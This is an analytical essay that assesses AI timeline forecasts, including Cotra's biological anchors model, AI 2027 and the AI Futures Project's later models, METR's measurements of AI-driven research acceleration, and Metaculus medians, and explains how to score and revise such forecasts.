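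Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress for two reasons. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. This adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of the error. The rest came from the data itself, because matching an old image classifier is an easy task on which most of the possible gains had already been made, and efficiency has improved much faster at the frontier. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

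Scoring each input separately can also change who looks better. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the computing power needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years. This was closer than Cotra's estimate to the actual rate of algorithmic progress, though their question covered only that narrow task. But they expected computing costs to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years, and they put the largest training run of 2024 at $35 million. With these inputs, the model gave a median of about 2090. Overall, the superforecasters did worse than Cotra, although they did better on algorithmic progress, the most important input.

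The "actual" rate of algorithmic progress is itself an estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year but questions what such figures mean. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher figure, but a commenter objects that the result depends on a few models whose developers used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. All of these estimates are far above Cotra's 1.3.

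### How errors on the same side multiply

If s, h and a are the yearly growth factors for spending, hardware and algorithms, and the gap to close is D powers of ten, then

years needed = D / log₁₀(s × h × a).

Alexander puts the gap at about twelve powers of ten. Suppose a forecaster expects the product of the three factors to be 2.5 a year, and some turn out 20% higher than she assumed.

| Factors that are 20% higher | Combined growth per year | Years needed |
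|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 30 |
| One | 3.0 | 25 |
| Two | 3.6 | 22 |
| All three | 4.3 | 19 |
| One, with another lower by the same ratio | 2.5 | 30 |

Three errors that each look modest together bring the date forward by eleven years. They are weak evidence about whether the forecaster is biased in one direction, since three independent errors, each equally likely to fall on either side, would all fall on the same side one time in four.

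In Crox's totals for Davidson's model, the assumed growth is a factor of 2.5 a year and the actual growth is about 12. Starting in 2020, the formula gives 30 years at the assumed rate and 11 at the actual rate, so the date moves from 2050 to 2031. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, the date would be 2033, so the broad conclusion holds even if that input is quite uncertain. However, the formula assumes that growth never slows, and training runs will eventually become unaffordable if they cost 2.5 times as much each year.

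Better growth figures explain only part of the change in Davidson's model. In *Takeoff Speeds Update*, they move its date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander implies. Crox also cut the computing power required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone would have moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox's central scenario, which also lets growth slow down, has full automation in 2027 or 2028. His figure of 2030 is the mean of scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. Updating the growth figures is a conditional evaluation with measured inputs, but the lower computing requirement is a new judgement that Crox admits is hard to ground in data, and it accounts for about half of the shift.

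Cotra could have shown more of this uncertainty in 2020. Alexander cites the researcher Marius Hobbhahn's objection that the model is overconfident because it treats core inputs as single values instead of distributions. If combined growth could plausibly have been a factor of 2 to 5 a year, the same gap would take between 17 and 40 years to close. The wide spread of the anchors hid how much the forecast also depended on the growth rates.

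### Did the model produce the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected AI much sooner, rejected the whole method. He doubted that we can learn much about what an AI will need from the brain's computing power, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes his essay against the method and mentions a not entirely serious even-odds bet he made on 2030.

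Yudkowsky later raised a second objection with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had put his own input values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky argued that if the same framework can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters start with an intuition and choose inputs to match it. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, but replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions and that a model is still useful for refining and sometimes changing beliefs.

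Cotra's account is consistent with either explanation. She wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020, and that this view changed from day to day. Her 2022 revision also came mostly from rethinking what transformative AI requires, which is the part of the model with the weakest data. The anchors span thirteen powers of ten. At growth of 2.5 times a year, each power of ten takes two and a half years, so the choice of anchor alone can move the date by more than thirty years, which supports Yudkowsky's objection.

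This argument is much weaker for the growth rates, because anyone can check those. Cotra published a number for algorithmic progress and its source, so critics could see that it was weak. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out early on that she had spent relatively little time on prices, spending and algorithms. If she had published only "about 2050", nobody could have traced the error. The superforecasters' answers also show that people don't simply accept a model's output. Hadshar used their inputs to calculate a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave a median of 3.75%.

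### Forecasts by direct judgement

Cotra's next recorded forecasts erred in both directions. She answered the AI Digest survey in December 2024 and scored her answers in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced its o3 result a week after she answered. Her revenue forecast was much too low, at $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion. She concluded that she must have multiplied the organisers' outdated starting figure by the growth she expected. The outdated figure accounts for about half of her error, as it does for the survey median's.

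In the same post, she forecast the longest time horizon, at 50% success, that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in computing power probably drives that trend, so extending it means assuming that this growth will continue.

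On 5 March Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Steady growth towards her forecast would have reached about 6 hours by then. The estimate was therefore one doubling ahead, though 6 hours was inside the interval. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Cotra's other evidence was that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and that AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

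The size of the error in Cotra's January forecast depends on which number counts as the outcome. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at about 16 hours, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. If that were still the longest reported horizon at the end of December, the outcome would fall just above her 20th percentile, and her forecast would count as too high. If the true figure is 100 hours, and her distribution was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the outcome is at about the 99th percentile. She had foreseen part of this measurement problem, since her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. Without a reliable measurement, the estimate of how far she missed comes from her own revised opinion.

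### Ten milestones for 2026

Cotra also named ten tasks that AI could not yet do. For five of them, she put the chance that AI would do each by the end of 2026 at about 80%, and for the other five at about 20%. In August she reviewed these forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Milestone | Forecast | Status on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
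| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably met |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Ambiguous |
| Make a coherent four-minute film | 80% | Not met, but close |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous |
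| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not met |
| Play the game Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | 20% | Not met |
| Make a text adventure or visual novel as good as a named favourite | 20% | Not met |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not met |

Some of these grades depend on judgement. Fable at first counted the forecast of a four-minute film as met, but the best examples the two models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. The forecast of a mathematics paper was hard to grade because AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that an AI could explain the work well enough to publish it. Cotra thought AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit".

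A calibrated forecaster would expect four of the first five milestones and one of the second five to be met by 31 December. If the ten were independent, there would be an 11% chance of seven or more being met and a 2% chance of eight or more. But they are correlated, since a model that can make a ten-minute film can also make a four-minute one, so even eight would be weaker evidence than the 2% suggests.

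If all five likely milestones happen and the mathematics paper is the only unlikely one to count, Cotra's average Brier score would be 0.10, better than the 0.16 she should expect if her probabilities were exactly right. Yet in August she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. These findings are compatible because ten yes-or-no results at a single deadline are too coarse to detect a difference in speed of that size. The dates when milestones are reached show it more clearly. So far those dates favour faster progress, although a review in August could identify milestones that had arrived early but not those that would arrive late.

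### Why she did not raise the larger probabilities

In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to an AI better than the top human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself without people, and 0.5% to an irrecoverable loss of control. In August she gave two reasons why reaching some of the ten milestones early did not mean she had to raise these probabilities automatically.

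One explanation for the surprise was that she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She knew how specific the tasks were when she set the probabilities, so this explains the surprise only if she had underestimated how much a clear specification helps. Her results are consistent with this. AI progress in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the answer, was well ahead of her forecast, while progress in organising events was roughly on track.

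Workplace evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents. METR lists both features among the differences between its tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes them in *Against the METR graph*. In November, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends predict. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends implied.

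AI research is also messy work, but progress there was faster than expected. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Cotra said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This is better evidence about automated research than performance in Pokémon games, and it supports raising the probability for the next few years. It gives much less reason to raise the 2026 forecast, because doubling the pace with human researchers still in place is far from replacing them.

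Her other reason was that people whose judgement she respected had told her in January that her numbers were probably too high. Suppose their views should have lowered her 10% to 7%. Evidence that multiplied the odds by 1.5 would then bring it back to 10%, so she would be right to leave her number alone. But this holds only if the advisers' forecasts did well, and many people in the field had expected less acceleration than METR found. If her advisers were among them, she should give their advice less weight now than in January.

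Small changes in definition can matter more than any of these adjustments. Cotra now prefers a different milestone, the point at which a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing its technical staff. She thinks it would come at about the same time as the milestone she forecast in January. But she has written on Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. An assessor should therefore score her January forecast by the definition she used then.

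## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's model

Cotra's 2020 model and most of the expert panels predicted slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, at first erred by predicting faster progress. Ten months later, its authors judged that AI was advancing at about two-thirds of the pace they had described. In November 2026 they changed their minds about the most important part, which was how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup now seemed larger than the scenario had described for that date, and far larger than their later model had predicted.

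### A most likely year is not a median

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. By the end of that year it has superintelligence.

Few of AI 2027's authors thought its events would probably happen so soon. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year (his mode). The others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

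On that reading, the authors gave an 80% chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario. They therefore expected the slower progress that occurred, and it provides little evidence about whether their forecasts were biased. Scoring the authors rather than the scenario requires their full probability distributions and the percentile at which the outcome falls.

The median is the forecast with the smallest expected absolute error in years. The mode is the best forecast only if the scoring rule rewards naming the exact year and gives no credit for coming close.

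A detailed story can also end sooner than its writer expects. Suppose it has four stages, each of which most likely takes 3 months but could take much longer, so the average is 6 (a gamma distribution with shape 2). A writer who picks the most likely length for every stage gets a story of 12 months. If the stages are independent, the most likely total is 21 months, the median is 23, and the chance of finishing within 12 is about 5%. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had tried to choose what was most likely on the main points and had then filled in details they knew to be unlikely. They also chose the year 2027 directly, so the example may not describe how they arrived at it.

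Confusing the mode with the median also exaggerates revisions. When the project released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Medians should be compared with medians. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with his 2035 would make that four-year revision look like an eight-year one.

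### Measuring the pace of progress

A scenario that runs too fast can still have events in the right order. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, therefore estimated how fast the world was moving along the path they had described. For a level that the world has already reached, the idea amounts to

pace = time the level took in the scenario ÷ time it took in reality.

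For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so the actual pace was 2/6, or 0.33, of the scenario's.

If the world has not yet reached the predicted level, one can divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. In AI 2027, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than 13, or about 0.2 times the predicted pace.

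Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress across all of AI 2027's quantitative predictions for 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. They then applied that pace to the rest of the scenario, in which takeoff begins about 21 months after April 2025 and ends about 33 months after. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, their estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

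This calculation assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario. But the early part of *AI 2027* is mostly ordinary growth, while the later part depends on AI speeding up its own development. Slow early growth in revenue or benchmark scores is therefore limited evidence about how strong that feedback will be.

The individual grades also varied widely.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Reality was |
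|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | slower |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | slower |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly faster |
| Time horizon at 80% success, against the published curve | 1 | 0.66 | slower |
| Time horizon at 80% success, against a central path from the model | 1 | 1.04 | slightly faster |

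The two results for the time horizon come from the same data, but the project's published curve contained an error and showed faster growth than the model behind the scenario implied. Readers who relied on the chart would conclude that the forecast was much too fast, while anyone who reran the model would find it almost exactly right.

The worst result was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the project itself estimated that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. Much of this error came from the starting estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their figure for early 2025 so much that their new figure for the end of the year was close to their original figure for the beginning.

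#### How the average changes the grade

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace.

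Suppose, with invented numbers, that those seven had a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread over four categories, had a pace of 0.5. Counting each prediction equally gives

(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73,

and counting each category equally gives

(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60.

The authors preferred the lower figure because they were most uncertain about what AI would be able to do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if they had chosen the weights before seeing the results.

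By July 2026 more data had raised the project's estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged. For that update the project dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the February and August figures do not cover the same questions. The largest remaining error was on a survey measure of public concern about AI. A commenter pointed out that public awareness does not change how fast AI improves, so the measure belongs in a grade of the scenario but not in an estimate of when powerful AI will arrive.

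The story's qualitative predictions did better at first. Coding agents became useful in 2025 while agents for everyday errands found few users, largely as AI 2027 had predicted. Its predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, but as of August there was no sign that it had.

### Titotal's critique of the first model

The scenario came with two quantitative models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extended METR's time horizon, at 80% success, until it reached a length the forecasters considered sufficient. They gave about 40% of the weight to a curve that started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

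In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of its main objections takes a single line of algebra. Leaving aside any further speed-up from AI research, the time needed for all future doublings together is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings therefore take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. One forecaster required a horizon of a month and a half of work, or roughly 250 hours, for a superhuman coder. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes 10 doublings, or 29 months. Reaching it from 15 nanoseconds takes 46 doublings, but still less than 45 months. A starting horizon 60 billion times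 shorter thus delays the superhuman coder by only about 15 months. The assumed 10% largely determined the date, yet the forecasters had given it no range of uncertainty.

Titotal also found that many other curves fit the data. METR had only 11 data points, and two three-parameter curves fit them almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In the second, more complex model, the project had fitted a curve to scores on the benchmark RE-Bench, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. Titotal noticed that the project's published time-horizon curve had not come from either model.

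The project paid titotal $500 and replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It admitted several errors, including a bug in how the model projected the growth of AI's effect on research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Fixing that bug moved the median forecast for the superhuman coder nine months later. That fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

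The AI Futures Project kept the accelerating curve. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so any path that reaches such an AI must eventually rise faster than an exponential. This is a fair reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

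The deeper disagreement was about whether to publish such models at all. Titotal argued that nobody should base decisions on a model without strong theory or a good fit to past data, and refused to offer a rival forecast. The AI Futures Project replied that people have to make decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that using a flawed model alongside intuition is better than using intuition alone. That defence works best if readers know which numbers are guesses, and the original write-up didn't make this clear enough.

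### The model of December 2025

The project then rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, until a company could replace its entire coding staff with an "automated coder". In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The project calls an AI at that level a "superhuman AI researcher". The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

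Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in software. Coders, researchers and experiments improve the software, and better AI adds to the supply of coders and researchers. To represent uncertainty, the model runs many simulations, each with randomly drawn growth rates and other parameters.

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model gave December 2031 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, while the old model, with its accelerating curve, gave January 2027. About two of the five years of delay came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before full automation. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did including the computing power that experiments need. Updated parameters added the last year, including 0.6 years because the time horizon had grown more slowly than expected.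 Most of the shift therefore came from rethinking the model, and only a small part came from new data.

The effect was weaker partly because of diminishing returns, which the old model left out. In that model, AI that doubled the research effort would double the rate of progress forever. In reality, the easy improvements run out, so sustaining a given rate takes more and more effort. The bug titotal had found also accounted for part of the change.

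The new dates conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that an automated coder was no more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, adding a year for caution, which gave a median of 2030. He also thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

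In August 2026 the project stopped relying so heavily on time horizons. Its preferred method now extended the uplift in coding, U, by assuming that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. That gives

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 21 months,

or about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would have shortened the wait to 15 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the uplift was growing more slowly. As it turned out, the higher rate would have left him less surprised.

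### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the investigation that led Cotra's colleagues to estimate a doubling in the pace of progress. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, while stressing that this share was very uncertain. Applying it to the index gives

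1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

which is close to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the project took from the report.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large (at least 1.7) in November 2026. The project had made that forecast less than three months earlier. The new estimate was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, AI's effect on research had been the measure furthest behind the scenario, but by November a closely related measure was ahead.

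Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold rise in staff productivity, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI labour does not increase.

To get new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded every simulated path that did not match the new estimate. On the remaining paths, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the paths that matched only the November figure were accelerating faster. They also tried several simpler methods.

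| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, paths with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

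All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Most of their methods depend heavily on data from Anthropic over the same year, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

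Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake in both its parameters and its structure, and reached no firm conclusion. One of their main candidates is how the model treats coding when AI has almost fully automated it. The December revision is another obvious candidate, because it deliberately weakened the effect of AI on research before full automation. That correction was reasonable, since diminishing returns are real and the old code did have a bug, but it may have gone too far. If a superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027, the faulty April 2025 model will look better than its repaired successor, much as Mitchell's climate projection did well because its errors cancelled.

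### When to keep only the paths that fit

Discarding simulations that contradict the data is a normal way to update if the data are precise and one of the simulations is roughly right. Both conditions are doubtful here. The IPCC did something milder when it weighted climate models by their fit to past warming.

METR's range for the acceleration is wide, from 1.3 to 3, so paths that miss 1.7 should get less weight but still count. Suppose the model allowed three values for the speed-up due to AI, with the probabilities in the second column below, all invented except the 4%. Suppose also that METR's estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction, which is roughly what its range implies if 90% of such ranges contain the true value.

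| True speed-up due to AI | Probability before the report | After an estimate of 1.7 | After strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 70% | 53% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 26% | 39% | 0% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 8% | 100% |

Given METR's estimate, someone who trusted this model would raise the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up only from 4% to 8%. The estimate would also be weaker evidence against the model than "under 4%" suggests. Even if the model were right, METR would report a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more about 13% of the time, because some estimates come out too high.

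A good reply is that nobody should have trusted the model so much. A forecaster who already doubted the 4% should move further towards 1.7. More evidence would also reduce the noise, and METR had some that the public can't see. Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about the data, so the hidden evidence was evidently not decisive either.

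The second condition matters more for the dates. Filtering can only select from the explanations in the model. In this model, a large speed-up due to AI usually means strong feedback, which then grows. If the true cause lies outside the model, the surviving paths will fit the present for the wrong reason and go on to predict an explosion.

METR suggested that progress may have been unusually slow during its baseline period, and that the index, which consists of easily checked tasks, may exaggerate the real improvement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Ramez Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments, could still be.

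By the project's own figures, the speed-up rose from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November, so the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. If feedback keeps it growing at that rate, progress in May 2027 will be about 3.5 times as fast as in the past (1 + 0.7 × 3.5). If the rise came from a one-time change in how researchers work, the speed-up will still be about 1.7. A new measurement next spring could distinguish these cases even if it were as noisy as METR's.

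An assessor can test the surviving paths before then, because they also cover the present. On a typical path, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher at the leading company. In preliminary results, P-Zero Research, a new research organisation, found Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, which supports those paths. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and made few fully autonomous contributions. If better tests show that AI's research taste is well below the human median, the filtering has kept the wrong paths, and the project should change the model's structure instead of its parameters.

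Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and Kokotajlo had partly relied on his opinion, so their errors are not independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that anyone who changed their mind because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before the report.

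A range from 2027 to 2029 seems easier to defend than February 2027. The filtered median is the earliest result in the project's table, and it depends most on the model that had just failed.

### Sixteen-minute tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used data on real work to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. Naam reports that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google with 80% reliability. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, and the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high.

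Some of the gap was expected. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that the AI Futures Project had warned of such a difference. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves the benchmark extrapolations too high by a factor of three or four and the scenario too high by a factor of more than ten.

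A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about three years, because it equals five doublings at the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure has grown so slowly. If that continues, the delay will be much longer. But this is a few months of data from one company, and the mix of tasks can change as staff learn what to delegate. If they give a better model harder work, its success rate may hardly rise.

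Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's estimate of acceleration is about Anthropic alone. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher who hands an AI dozens of short tasks a day may work much faster even though the AI can't be trusted with any task that takes an hour.

As of autumn 2026, *AI 2027* had greatly overestimated the length of task that AI can reliably complete in real work, but its forecast of how much AI would speed up research was five months too late. In the scenario, AI sped up research by taking over longer and longer jobs. METR's figures are better evidence about how quickly capabilities will improve while a company's researchers are still there, but Naam's are better evidence about when the company could do without them, and give good reason to doubt the project's 2027 date for that milestone.

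## Dates for general AI that keep being revised

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Nobody can yet say which dates were closest. Most forecasts of general AI, a system that can do nearly everything people can do, can't yet be scored by signed error or outcome percentile, because both require a known outcome. But many forecasters have given several dates for the same event, and some critics think a long run of revisions in one direction is enough to show bad reasoning.

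### Metaculus's dates since 2020

The longest public series of forecasts comes from two Metaculus questions. One, about "weakly general" AI, dates from early 2020. The other, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August and is stricter. Its criteria, listed in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, include that one system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a detailed model car when given suitable robotics, and average at least 90% on MMLU.

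| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | – |
| Early 2022 | 2042 | 2052 |
| About May 2022 | – | 2035 |
| July 2022 | – | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Around early 2025 | December 2026 | January 2032, then April 2030 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
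| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures up to September 2022 are the least certain. Most come from comments on a LessWrong post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the October figures, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives those for weakly general AI in 2020 and 2023. The later figures come from Metaculus itself.

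The median forecast date for general AI is now about 21 years earlier than it was in early 2022, but 17 years of that shift happened in spring 2022. Since then the median has swung by up to eight years, for a net move of only four or five years earlier. The median for weakly general AI has moved later since 2023, and no system had met the criteria by the January 2026 date.

Some of the movement may come from changes in who answered. Metaculus listed 1,437 forecasters on the copy of the stricter question that gave January 2032, and the question had about 1,900 by mid-2026.

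The labels have changed too. The web address of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still contains "first artificial general intelligence system", without "weakly". Comparing the early forecast for "AGI", about 2051, with the October 2022 median for general AI gives a revision of 11 years, but the revision is 23 years if the same question is used for both dates.

### Forecasters who changed direction

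In 2025 several well-known forecasters moved their dates for general AI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier (Wiblin 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Early in 2026 Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, released a video explaining why experts' dates had moved later, just as those dates began to move earlier again.

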